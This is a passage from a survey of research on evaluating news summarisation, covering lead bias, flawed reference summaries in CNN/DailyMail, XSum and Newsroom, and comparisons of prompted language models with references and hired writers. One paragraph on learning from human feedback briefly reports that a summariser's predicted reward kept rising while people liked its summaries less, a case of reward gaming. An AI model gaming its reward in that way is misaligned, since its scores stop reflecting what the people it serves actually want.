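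The strongest evidence that recent models recognise important content by its meaning comes from Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who work for Glasp, a company that makes a tool for highlighting web pages. They collected 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 readers, and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 to rank the sentences by importance. Because readers tend to highlight early and long sentences, the researchers compared each popular sentence with unhighlighted ones of similar position and length in the same document.

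When the models kept a fifth of each document, GPT-5.4 kept 38% of the popular sentences and 20% of the matched ones. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better. A rule that kept the opening fifth seemed to agree with readers before the matching, but the matching removed its advantage. A single human reader agreed with the other readers about as well as GPT-5.4 did. The models' results are a marked change from those of the extractive models of 2019, which gained only about a point of ROUGE from reading the words, although the tasks are different. Ranking sentences also differs from writing a summary, most web documents are not news, and the wording of the prompt changed the result by a factor of two.

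### Convention or shortcut?

Xing and colleagues consider it "completely fine" for a summariser to learn lead bias if the articles it will later receive have the same bias. They are right about news, because editors choose what goes at the top and their choice is good evidence of what matters. A model that ignores position loses that evidence, and the version without position scored three points lower.

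BanditSum takes 70% of its sentences from the lead, compared with 27% in the best selection, but even that is not clearly a mistake. Suppose the first sentence belongs in the ideal summary for 40% of articles, and any other given sentence for 10%. A system that cannot detect the exceptions does best by always choosing the first sentence. It would then choose that sentence far more often than the ideal summaries do, but choosing it less often would lower its score. Heavy reliance on the lead is therefore mainly a sign that the model cannot detect when an article departs from the convention. The Indiana pizzeria story is one such article, and a person sees within seconds that its opening does not summarise it.

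CNN/DailyMail scores reveal little about that ability. If a model gained ten ROUGE points on the 100 test articles whose key content appears latest in the text, its average over all 11,490 would rise by only 0.09. That gain would be too small to detect, since See and colleagues give a margin of error of up to 0.25 for their scores. The average also doesn't show whether a model read the whole article and judged the opening most important, or read only the opening.

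The difference matters for other kinds of text. *ARC* (2025), a study of long legal cases, reports that language models drew mostly on the beginning and end of the source, although the reference summaries for one collection followed no such pattern. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) describe the same tendency in summaries of conversations. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on long inputs and found their summaries less faithful to the middle than to the beginning and end. Faithfulness also fell when the team moved the most important document to the middle.

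Wan and colleagues treat inputs of about 2,000 tokens or more as long, while CNN/DailyMail articles average fewer than 800 and rarely have their main point in the middle. A good score on CNN/DailyMail is therefore weak evidence that a model will summarise a contract or a court judgment well. Even for news, separate scores for articles with their main content at the start, in the middle or at the end would be more informative than the usual average.

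## Errors and noise in the articles and reference summaries

Some faults in the datasets come from how programs collected the text, unlike copying and lead bias, which come from how journalists write. DeepMind's script and Newsroom's crawler took whatever text they found in the expected part of a web page, and nobody read the resulting pairs of articles and summaries one by one. As a result, some reference summaries are wrong, incomplete or not summaries at all.

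### Six kinds of fault

Bullet points joined by a program don't always make a connected text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) includes the reference summary of a Daily Mail story about a £140,000 Hermes handbag. The first sentence describes a "rare tote", the second calls the bag a good investment, and the third says that Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham are fans of Hermes, but the summary never says that Hermes made the bag. The headline on the original page probably made that clear. *SummEval* (2020) lists the same weakness in CNN/DailyMail references, along with dates that refer to nothing.

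*Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets* (Bommasani and Cardie, 2020) tried to measure the coherence of summaries with BERT, a language model that can estimate how likely one sentence is to follow another. Coherence scores averaged 0.964 for CNN/DailyMail summaries, 0.981 for Newsroom summaries and 0.994 for abstracts of computer science papers. The order is plausible, but the gap between the two news datasets is small compared with the variation within each.

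A second fault is that some reference summaries state facts missing from the article. This is most common in XSum, whose builders cut the opening sentence from each article to use as the summary. Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, give the example of a reference summary about Katie Archibald winning omnium gold at the European Track Championships in Paris. The remaining text reports the win but doesn't give her first name, the event, the championships or the city. In Newsroom, a failure to extract the article text can have the same effect. Bommasani and Cardie found one "article" that was only a Telegraph copyright notice, paired with a summary about David Moyes signing two players for Sunderland.

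Leftover web-page text is easier to recognise. One CNN/DailyMail summary, about a charity award for the footballer Didier Drogba, ends "CLICK HERE for all the latest Chelsea news". The articles contain it too, and some Daily Mail stories begin with the reporter's name and the times the story was published and updated.

Other references advertise the story. The whole reference for an article about Emily Maynard, the star of a television dating show, is "Bachelorette spoiler alert". This group also includes Newsroom's invitation to read the *Washington Post* and descriptions that consist only of a section name, such as "Sports".

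Some of Newsroom's descriptions are just the opening of the article, cut off too soon. These may be automatically generated descriptions that the dataset's filter missed. One contains the phrase "cordial praise to the American publishers of these splendid volumes" and ends a sentence later without naming the books. CNN/DailyMail has less of this problem because each bullet point is complete in itself.

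Finally, Newsroom can contain several copies of the same news agency report, because such reports appear on many sites and Grusky and colleagues merged pages only by web address. The foxsports.com summary about the coach Charlie Strong, for example, credits the Associated Press. None of the audits below counted duplicates.

### How common the faults are

Kryściński and colleagues read through reference summaries, noted the flaws that kept recurring and wrote text-search patterns to count them. The patterns found links to other articles, placeholder text, web code and passages with no information:

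| Flawed pairs | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.47% | 5.92% | 4.19% |
| Newsroom | 3.21% | 3.22% | 3.17% |

Newsroom's three rates are almost equal, as expected from a random split. In CNN/DailyMail, the test set's rate is nearly nine times the training set's. The test set consists mostly of the newest Daily Mail articles, so the most likely explanation is that the Daily Mail had begun to put more links among its bullet points. A model is therefore trained on fairly clean references, but about 480 of the references used to score it contain this kind of text.

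Text-search patterns can't detect an unsupported fact in a well-formed sentence. For *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, two researchers independently read 200 CNN/DailyMail pairs and gave each a single label. They agreed on 68% of the pairs and settled the rest by discussion with a third researcher. In 18% of the pairs, the summary contained a name, date or other information that the article lacked. With a sample of 200, the margin of error on that figure is about five percentage points either way. No summary ended abruptly or was unrelated to its article. These three faults together affected 55% of the pairs sampled from XSum and 44.5% of those from Gigaword, the headline dataset.

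The 18% and the 4% measure different kinds of fault. The researchers classified the Drogba summary as "inference", one of their three categories of sound summaries, despite its "CLICK HERE" line. This audit would therefore have passed some of the pairs that Kryściński and colleagues counted as flawed, so the share with either kind of fault could be above 18%.

Bommasani and Cardie covered both datasets, but they looked for trouble where they expected it. They ranked the training pairs by how much the summary compressed the article and by how many of its words were new, then read ten pairs from the top and bottom tenth of each ranking. They called a pair low quality if, for example, the summary was unintelligible without the article, left out plainly critical information or gave a whole sentence to a side issue:

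| Pairs drawn from | CNN/DailyMail, low quality | Newsroom, low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Most compressed tenth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Least compressed tenth | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tenth with most new words | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Tenth with fewest new words | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

These are rates for unusual pairs, so they don't apply to a whole dataset. As a rough minimum, low-quality pairs would make up 14% of CNN/DailyMail (a tenth of each of 50%, 20%, 40% and 30%, added together) and 21% of Newsroom if the four tenths didn't overlap and every other pair were sound. The estimate is rough because each group had only ten pairs and some pairs must fall into two groups. Still, Newsroom did worse in three groups and no better in the fourth. Its most compressed summaries were often section names, and those with the most new words were often vague or unrelated to the article. Some of the most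 heavily copied summaries were openings that made no sense alone, although the two researchers found that the opening of a news story usually works well as a summary.

### Omissions are harder to judge

An auditor can check an unsupported fact against the article, but it is harder to judge whether a summary has left out something critical, because readers often disagree about what is critical. In the five-writer study by Kryściński and colleagues, a majority agreed on an average of only 0.63 sentences per article.

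Each person used about 1.6 of an article's 16.6 sentences. Together, the five people used 5.4 different sentences per article, but only one person used 3.7 of those. If everyone had picked sentences at random, a majority would have agreed on about 0.13 sentences per article. The actual figure is five times as high, so readers share some sense of what matters, but not enough to determine the contents of a three-sentence summary.

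One of the articles was about the illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium, which failed to sell at auction. Without guidance, one writer mentioned the other sports memorabilia on sale, and another said the owner wanted to pass the letters to someone younger. When writers were given set questions, both published summaries included the day of the auction, the owner and the year of installation, as the questions required. Over all 100 articles, the questions cut the share of sentences that only one person supported from 69% to 47%. Removing every false statement from CNN/DailyMail would therefore still leave references that reflect one editor's choice of facts.

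### How a bad reference affects scores and training

When the reference contains a fact that the article lacks, a summary that keeps to the article loses points. The Archibald reference, shortened to twelve words, reads "Katie Archibald won omnium gold at the European Track Championships in Paris". Two invented candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Supported by the article? | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
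|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archibald won gold, her second title in two days | yes | 4/9 | 4/12 | 0.38 |
| Katie Archibald won omnium gold at the World Track Championships in London | no | 10/12 | 10/12 | 0.83 |

The second candidate gives the wrong championships and city, but it scores more than twice as high because its guesses for the first name and the event are correct.

A fact missing from the article lowers the maximum score less when the reference is longer. The formula for the Fragments oracle, $2c/(1+c)$, also gives the highest possible ROUGE-1 F1 for a faithful summary that can supply only a share *c* of the reference's words. If the reference includes a two-word name that the article lacks, the maximum is 0.86 for an 8-word Gigaword headline, 0.96 for a 27-word Newsroom description and 0.98 for a 54-word CNN/DailyMail summary. This helps to explain why, in *How well do you know your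 summarization datasets?*, models scored relatively well on CNN/DailyMail pairs with missing facts.

Leftover text lowers scores in the same way. Kryściński and colleagues show a 40-word reference about the footballer Michael Carrick whose last ten words are a link to a story about a Christmas party. A system that reproduced the other 30 words perfectly would score 0.86. Every system loses points on such a reference, so the ranking changes little unless one system has learned to write links.

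Training on faulty pairs also teaches a model to make up details. When the reference summary includes the name "Katie" but the article only says "Archibald", the model has to produce the first name from earlier training or guess it. Training rewards correct guesses, so the model also learns to guess details about people it has no information on.

Zhang and colleagues' human ratings fit this account. The summarisation model Pegasus scored 0.97 out of 1 for faithfulness after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, but 0.57 after fine-tuning on XSum. XSum's one-sentence summaries require more rewording, which could also cause errors. But Instruct Davinci, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, scored 0.97 on XSum articles when given only an instruction. Its score fell to 0.77 when the prompt included five XSum articles and their references as examples. Five CNN/DailyMail examples lowered its score on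 that dataset only from 0.99 to 0.98.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) tested this more directly. The researchers divided XSum's training pairs into about 50,000 in which the article contained every name in the reference and 150,000 in which it did not. They then trained models on different mixes of the two groups, keeping the total number of pairs fixed. Models trained on more pairs from the second group produced fewer true names but got higher ROUGE scores. The test references also include names missing from their articles, so a model that learns to add such names can score higher.

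CNN/DailyMail's references are much cleaner, and their flaws can't explain all the errors of models trained on them. Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by abstractive systems from 2017 and 2018 and found factual errors in 60, or 30%, compared with the 18% of references that contain unsupported information. Many of the errors, such as the claim that the teacher Brady Olson had opened fire, misstate facts that are clear in the article.

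### Filtering the pairs

The simplest repair is to delete suspect pairs before training. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) reports that this alone reduces the number of invented names in a model's summaries. Guo and colleagues filtered more extensively, using three automatic checkers. BERTScore here compares the summary with the article instead of a reference, BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article, and DAE tests whether each grammatical relation in the summary follows from the article. They deleted every pair that scored in the lowest quarter on any checker, which left 153,666 CNN/DailyMail training pairs, or 53.5% of the original set.

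They then fine-tuned the same small BART model on the full training set, the filtered set and a random set as large as the filtered one. Higher is better in every column, which for BARTScore means closer to zero. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words missing from the article:

| CNN/DailyMail training pairs | BERTScore | BARTScore | DAE | BLANC | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
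| All | 0.9346 | −2.577 | 0.9001 | 0.1593 | 23.77 |
| Random 53.5% | 0.9332 | −2.662 | 0.9046 | 0.1538 | 22.80 |
| Filtered 53.5% | 0.9364 | −2.600 | 0.9073 | 0.1556 | 23.67 |

Filtering raised DAE by 0.007, but deleting pairs at random achieved more than half of that gain. BARTScore and BLANC were worse than with the full set. The clearest benefit was needing less data, since the filtered half gave nearly the same ROUGE-2 as the full set, while a random half scored a full point lower. On XSum, where there was more to remove, filtering raised DAE from 0.420 to 0.447, and random deletion lowered it.

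Even the XSum gain still needs to be checked by people. Guo and colleagues used the same three automatic checkers to choose the training pairs and to judge the results, so a model's scores could rise just because it learned what those checkers score highly. They list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

The filter also removed many sound summaries. It used a fixed cut-off of a quarter of the pairs for each checker, regardless of how many pairs actually contained errors. If 18% of training pairs contain unsupported information, as in the hand audit, then at least three-fifths of the deleted CNN/DailyMail pairs contained none.

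Not every unsupported word is an error. One of Guo and colleagues' examples of an inconsistent reference comes from XL-Sum, a multilingual collection of BBC articles. The article says that 10 jobs will go in Haverfordwest and 20 in Aspatria, Cumbria. The reference says that 30 jobs are at risk in Pembrokeshire and the Lake District. The editor summarised well by adding the numbers and replacing two small towns with places that more readers would know. Only the company's name and the fact that the plants are creameries come from outside the article. *Hallucinated but Factual!* reports 7,358 names that its checking model classed as true although they were absent from the source.

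Filtering by names also has the side effect of favouring vague summaries. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) kept only pairs in which the article contained every name in the summary. In all four datasets it tested, including CNN/DailyMail, the remaining summaries had fewer names on average. A summary with six names has more chances to fail such a test than a summary with one.

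Small datasets lose too much training data when unsupported summaries are filtered out. *mFACE* (2022) tested whether XL-Sum's articles supported their summaries, and more than half of the summaries passed in only three of 45 languages. Scottish Gaelic kept 557 of its 1,313 training pairs. *mFACE* also warns that the gain in accuracy may come with lower summary quality.

### Correcting or replacing the references

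Another method wastes less data by keeping the pair and ignoring only the unsupported words in its summary during training. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) used an error detector to find these words and reports that the resulting XSum models were more factual. Guo and colleagues object that skipping isolated words may cause other problems, because a model reads each word in the context of the others. They preferred to delete the whole pair, but did not compare the two methods.

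Rewriting is the only option when nearly all references are faulty. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) works with doctors' summaries, almost all of which include something that the patient's record lacks. Its method matches each summary sentence with one to five sentences from the record and checks whether they support it. A model then rewrites the unsupported sentences, keeping what is true and adding relevant facts from the record where the sentence would otherwise become too short. The same approach could save CNN/DailyMail summaries in which one sentence out of four is faulty.

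Some researchers replace the references altogether for testing. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarise 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. *SQuALITY* (2022) cites the stray web text in CNN/DailyMail as a reason to commission summaries of short stories instead. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that a freelance summary takes about 15 minutes to write. At that rate, replacing all 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test references would take nearly 2,900 hours, and replacing those in the training set would take about 72,000.

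That study therefore used references written by large language models, which can produce hundreds in a few hours. These references avoid the stray web page text and disconnected bullet points, but they reflect the writing patterns of the model that produced them, so a similarity score will tend to favour systems that write like it. New test references of any kind also make a system's scores incomparable with those in earlier papers, unless someone can rescore the older systems' outputs.

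## Prompted language models against the reference summaries and hired writers

ROUGE scores are only as reliable as the reference summaries, so researchers have asked people to rate the references alongside other summaries. Raters judged the CNN/DailyMail references poorly, first in comparison with sentences copied from the article and then with summaries by language models given only a short instruction.

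### A model trained on people's choices

The first of these ratings came from a project about Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI looked for a better way to train a summariser than having it imitate reference summaries, because imitation teaches a model the bad ones along with the good. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same post, recorded which one each person preferred, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each summary a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B is

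$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.73. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to write higher-scoring summaries, with a penalty for moving far from its starting version. When the penalty was too weak, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

The team did not train on CNN/DailyMail because simple copying already works so well there. They used it as a transfer test instead, to see how a model that had learned from Reddit would summarise news. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. The three OpenAI models in the table are the same size:

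| Source of the summaries | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI model, fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 300 | 5.40 |
| OpenAI model, trained on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
| OpenAI model, fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

The model trained on comparisons came within 0.15 points of the one fine-tuned on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long and its ROUGE scores were much lower. ROUGE was also a weak guide to which of two summaries by the same news-trained model a rater would choose. Raters chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score 55% of the time and the longer summary 62% of the time.

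Raters preferred the article's first three sentences (Lead-3) to the reference summary, which is a worse result for the dataset. Lead-3's summaries were 50% longer, which helped them cover more. But when Stiennon and colleagues estimated Lead-3's score at the references' average length, it was still slightly higher than the references' score, at 5.68.

The team then reread some of the comparisons to check for rater mistakes. Raters had scored Lead-3 at least three points above the reference in 20 of 143 cases, and had put the reference ahead by a similar margin in only seven. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point. The team attributes this to publishers often writing bullet points for someone who has just read the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten of the 20 contained information that was not in the article. Excluding these 20 cases would have improved the references'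 score relative to Lead-3 by about half a point, but excluding only the references' worst results is bound to help them.

### GPT-3 on new articles

Goyal and colleagues tested whether a model given only an instruction could beat models fine-tuned on the datasets. They used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The standard test articles might have been in its training data, so they collected 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC, all published between March and June 2022. They left out the Daily Mail because they considered it an unreliable source.

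BRIO, T0 and GPT-3 each summarised every article. BRIO was fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail for the CNN articles and on XSum for the BBC articles. T0, which is smaller than GPT-3, was trained on many tasks written as instructions, including summarisation. GPT-3 received each article with a request to summarise it in three sentences for CNN or one for the BBC, and it wrote the requested number of sentences 98% of the time.

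The version of BRIO trained on XSum's shortened articles often failed on complete BBC articles, and about 30% of its outputs were plainly broken. The researchers replaced each of these with one of BRIO's lower-ranked candidates or, if none was better, ran the model again without the article's first sentence.

For each publisher, 60 people judged five articles each, which gave three judges per article. They lived in the United States for CNN and in the United Kingdom for the BBC. Each person picked the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed, and explained the choice. The researchers deliberately gave no definition of quality and asked people which summary they would want to see while browsing the web. The table gives the percentage of articles for which most judges picked a system:

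| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | BBC, best | BBC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |

For both publishers, GPT-3's lead over the second-placed system is too large to be chance. But all three judges agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and more than 60% of the CNN articles had at least one judge who chose BRIO.

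On CNN, GPT-3's summaries were nine words longer than BRIO's on average, but length had little to do with the votes. The difference in length and the difference in votes had a correlation of only 0.17. A story about mortgage rates shows how the styles differed. BRIO's summary opens with the exact average rate for the week, 5.09%, and the date the week ended. GPT-3's gives no figures and says that rates are well above last year's and that many buyers can't afford a home. It then adds, from later in the article, that the US central bank is raising interest rates. Across all the CNN articles, BRIO's summaries included more names, dates and percentages, 12.9 per 100 words against 10.5 for GPT-3's. The researchers' impression was that the two were about equally informative and that GPT-3's were easier to read.

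The judges' complaints about the losing systems were more specific. On the BBC articles, they often criticised BRIO for misleading or false statements, a known weakness of models trained on XSum. On CNN, they found that T0's summaries were too short and used long quotations instead of key points.

Users can also prompt a model for kinds of summary that the datasets don't contain. The researchers picked two names from each CNN article and asked for a summary focused on each. In about 70% of cases, most judges preferred GPT-3's summary to one from a fine-tuned model built for this purpose. Broader questions gave mixed results. For example, when GPT-3 was asked who was the defendant or under investigation in an article about classified documents at Donald Trump's home, it also wrongly listed the FBI and the Department of Justice.

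### Why the automatic scores disagreed

Goyal and colleagues also scored the systems on 500 test articles from each of four datasets. Each cell gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and no Newsroom version of BRIO was available:

| System | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 38.5 / 17.1 / 31.4 | 49.3 / 24.8 / 39.2 | 49.7 / 26.0 / 41.0 | – |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned | 34.9 / 14.6 / 28.2 | 45.8 / 23.0 / 36.7 | 48.0 / 24.8 / 39.6 | 39.2 / 27.7 / 35.7 |
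| GPT-3 | 31.9 / 11.3 / 24.7 | 38.7 / 14.2 / 28.1 | 28.8 / 7.6 / 20.6 | 27.4 / 10.7 / 22.2 |

GPT-3 trailed BRIO by 6.7 ROUGE-L points on CNN, 11.1 on the Daily Mail and 20.4 on XSum. It also scored below Lead-3. Its CNN/DailyMail scores, weighted by each publisher's share of the full test set, come to about 38.0 for ROUGE-1 and 14.0 for ROUGE-2, while See and colleagues reported 40.3 and 17.7 for Lead-3. On Newsroom, GPT-3 scored 27.4 and 10.7, while the original Newsroom paper reported 30.5 and 21.3 for Lead-3.

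Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but they generally trusted a gap of five points or more to show which system people would prefer. Here the gap was larger than that, and people preferred the lower-scoring system.

BRIO and Pegasus scored higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE because they had learned to imitate the reference summaries, which ROUGE rewards, while GPT-3's instruction specified only the number of sentences. BRIO also had higher BERTScores than GPT-3 on all three datasets where BRIO was run, so synonyms alone don't explain the gap.

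The evidence for the reversal has two gaps. People judged summaries of articles from 2022, while the ROUGE scores come from the older test sets, so nobody compared votes and scores on the same summaries. Nobody judged summaries of Newsroom articles either. GPT-3's low ROUGE scores on Newsroom are consistent with the reversal, but they don't establish that readers would have preferred its summaries to Pegasus's. Pegasus scored 6 points higher than Lead-3 on ROUGE-2, probably because it had learned when a publisher's descriptions repeat the opening of the article.

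Metrics that compare a summary only with the article, not with the reference, should avoid the problem. Goyal and colleagues tried seven, and none matched people's ranking of the systems on both CNN and BBC-style summaries. Two of them, BLANC and SUPERT, measure general quality. SUPERT does this by comparing the summary with the article sentences it identifies as important. On CNN, both metrics put T0 last, as people did, but they placed BRIO narrowly above GPT-3, by 0.559 to 0.556 on SUPERT and 0.080 to 0.075 on BLANC.

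The other five check faithfulness, and some of them were further off. On CNN, DAE gave BRIO and T0 0.76 each and GPT-3 only 0.67, although the researchers rarely found a factual error in GPT-3's summaries. They suggest two causes. DAE and another checker, FactCC, were trained with reference summaries as examples of correct text, so the references' style still influenced the scores. The designs of two others, QuestEval and QAFactEval, were tested only on the output of fine-tuned models, which make different kinds of mistakes from GPT-3.

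The metrics also tended to give lower scores to systems that reworded more. On XSum, GPT-3 stayed closer to the article's wording than BRIO and had a DAE score of 0.64, against BRIO's 0.30. BRIO's low score was partly justified, given the judges' complaints about false statements.

### Ten models and the effect of instruction tuning

GPT-3's success left open what had made it a good summariser. Zhang and colleagues compared ten language models with and without instruction tuning, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They ran all ten with five example summaries in the prompt and six of them also with no examples. With BRIO and Pegasus added, that made 18 systems. Three crowd workers rated each summary of 100 CNN/DailyMail and 100 XSum validation articles. Faithfulness is the share of yes votes, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5. The table gives a selection for CNN/DailyMail:

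| Source of the summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, no examples | 0.29 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, no examples | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, five examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruct Ada, 350 million, no examples | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Curie, 6.7 billion, no examples | 0.97 | 4.24 | 4.59 |
| Instruct Davinci, 175 billion, no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
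| BRIO, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| Reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |

Fifteen of the 18 systems beat the references on coherence, and 14 beat them on faithfulness and on relevance. The faithfulness figure agrees well with the hand audit of CNN/DailyMail that found unsupported information in 18% of pairs. XSum's references scored much lower on faithfulness, at 0.37.

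Instruct Ada beat the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all three ratings with about one five-hundredth of the parameters. The researchers inferred the Instruct models' sizes from their names. Among the instruction-tuned models, size made almost no difference beyond 6.7 billion parameters.

The large untuned model could summarise, but it often didn't do what it was asked. Its summary of the story about the £140,000 Hermes bag wrongly calls the bag the most expensive in the world and then continues with a question, "What is the main idea of the article?" Giving the model five reference summaries as examples raised its relevance score from 3.50 to 4.34. Instruct Davinci, which already followed the request without examples, scored slightly lower with them, falling from 4.60 to 4.49.

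Zhang and colleagues could not say which part of instruction tuning mattered. OpenAI had not published the full details, and the training may have included good summaries, people's choices between summaries, or just a wide variety of tasks. The earlier Reddit experiment supports the idea that people's choices mattered. Of two models of the same size that learned from the same kind of post, the one trained on people's choices scored 5.25 on news, compared with 4.41 for the one trained on written summaries. The higher-scoring model also wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the difference.

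### Hired writers

Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers because bullet points that publishers wrote for another purpose are a poor measure of how well people can summarise. The writers had experience with blog posts or product descriptions and had done well on five trial articles. Three writers summarised each of 50 CNN/DailyMail and 50 XSum articles in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Each summary took around 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit, so the researchers asked it for 25 words to get about 50.

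Crowd workers gave the hired writers' summaries and the model's similar ratings. The writers scored 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, and the model scored 0.98, 4.26 and 4.40. In a closer comparison, six people each read the same 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which were the model's. Overall, they chose the writers and the model equally often.

The writers and the model tied because the six readers' opposing preferences cancelled out in the average. Some readers consistently favoured the writers and others consistently favoured the model. Agreement between the six was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A different panel could easily have preferred one or the other overall.

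Instruct Davinci copied more from the articles than the writers did, with a density of 12.1 against 2.07 and coverage of 0.92 against 0.81. In ten pairs that the researchers analysed by hand, both the model and the writers often merged sentences, but only the model copied whole sentences. The six readers found the writers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time, although the researchers had expected the writers' rewording to fit more facts into the same space. Agreement among the readers was higher on this question, at 0.32.

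One of the six readers had also been one of the writers. This person's own summaries had a density of only 2.5, but as a reader they chose the model's 57% of the time. People may therefore write in one style and prefer to read another. If so, developers still could not learn exactly what readers want from a skilled writer's reference summary.

The 2024 models that Wang and colleagues measured copied only slightly more than the hired writers, so Instruct Davinci's heavy copying is not typical of large language models.

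### What ROUGE could still rank

Goyal and colleagues concluded that the existing metrics were useless for judging GPT-3's summaries. Zhang and colleagues found more to save. For each dataset, they compared the ranking of their systems by ROUGE-L with the ranking by human ratings, using Kendall's tau:

| Human rating | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| Coherence | 0.48 | 0.71 |
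| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.30 |

A tau of 0.72 means that ROUGE-L and the raters put about 86% of pairs of systems in the same order. Some pairs were easy to order because the three untuned GPT-3 models prompted without examples had relevance ratings of 1.84, 1.93 and 3.50, while the other 15 systems were all rated between 3.85 and 4.60. If ROUGE-L ordered every pair involving those three as the raters did, its tau among the other 15 would be about 0.59, a weaker but still useful agreement on about four pairs in five.

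Most of ROUGE-L's serious errors came from comparing different kinds of system. It scored BRIO and Pegasus above all the prompted models, as it had in Goyal and colleagues' tests, although raters put several prompted models ahead of them. Among prompted models, one that led another by more than five ROUGE-L points usually had better human ratings. The two studies are therefore compatible. Developers could use ROUGE on CNN/DailyMail to help choose between two prompted models, but not to tell whether prompting was better than fine-tuning.

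This handicap persisted after GPT-3. The fine-tuned T5 that OpenAI's raters scored in 2020 had a ROUGE-1 of 43.5 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 3.1, released four years later, got 40.2 in Iyer and Caragea's tests, about the same as Lead-3.

The quality of the references explains much of the difference between the columns. XSum's references are reasonably coherent but often unfaithful, and on that dataset ROUGE-L correlated well with coherence but not at all with faithfulness. When the researchers rescored the XSum systems against the hired writers' summaries, the correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* cites this result as a reason for using model-written references.

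### Comparisons since 2025

In 2023 Pu and colleagues reported that people preferred language models' summaries to human ones, and concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. But in 2026 Liu and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

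None of the five collections they used was CNN/DailyMail or Newsroom. (One is called CNNSum, but it contains Chinese novels.) The closest is DiverseSumm, in which each summary covers several news articles about the same event. To rule out the possibility that the models had already seen the human summaries, the researchers also paid people to write new ones. The table shows how far human summaries scored above or below the average of the five models, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 24 sets of news articles:

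| Human summaries | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | +0.38 | +0.32 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Newly written | +0.44 | +0.38 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

Liu and colleagues think earlier studies found a tie, or a win for the models, because people who give one overall verdict are swayed by fluent writing and overlook missing facts. The models' small deficit in coherence fits that explanation. But Liu and colleagues' raters also ranked the summaries overall and preferred the human ones, so fluency can't be the whole explanation.

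The writers' working conditions probably matter more. Zhang and colleagues' freelancers took about 15 minutes to summarise one article. The writers in 2026 had to combine several articles, but they could take up to two hours and consult outside sources. A careful writer also has more room to outperform a model when combining several reports than when condensing a single story.

The choice of raters may also have contributed. Of 787 applicants, Liu and colleagues kept 167 whose scores on 20 trial items were close to an expert's, and they later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted away from the others'. This helps explain why agreement on the news summaries was between 0.70 and 0.78. It also means the results reflect a trained idea of quality, whereas Goyal and colleagues had asked ordinary readers what they liked, and a summary can satisfy one group but not the other. These results don't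 overturn the tie on single news articles, because the 2026 study did not include any.

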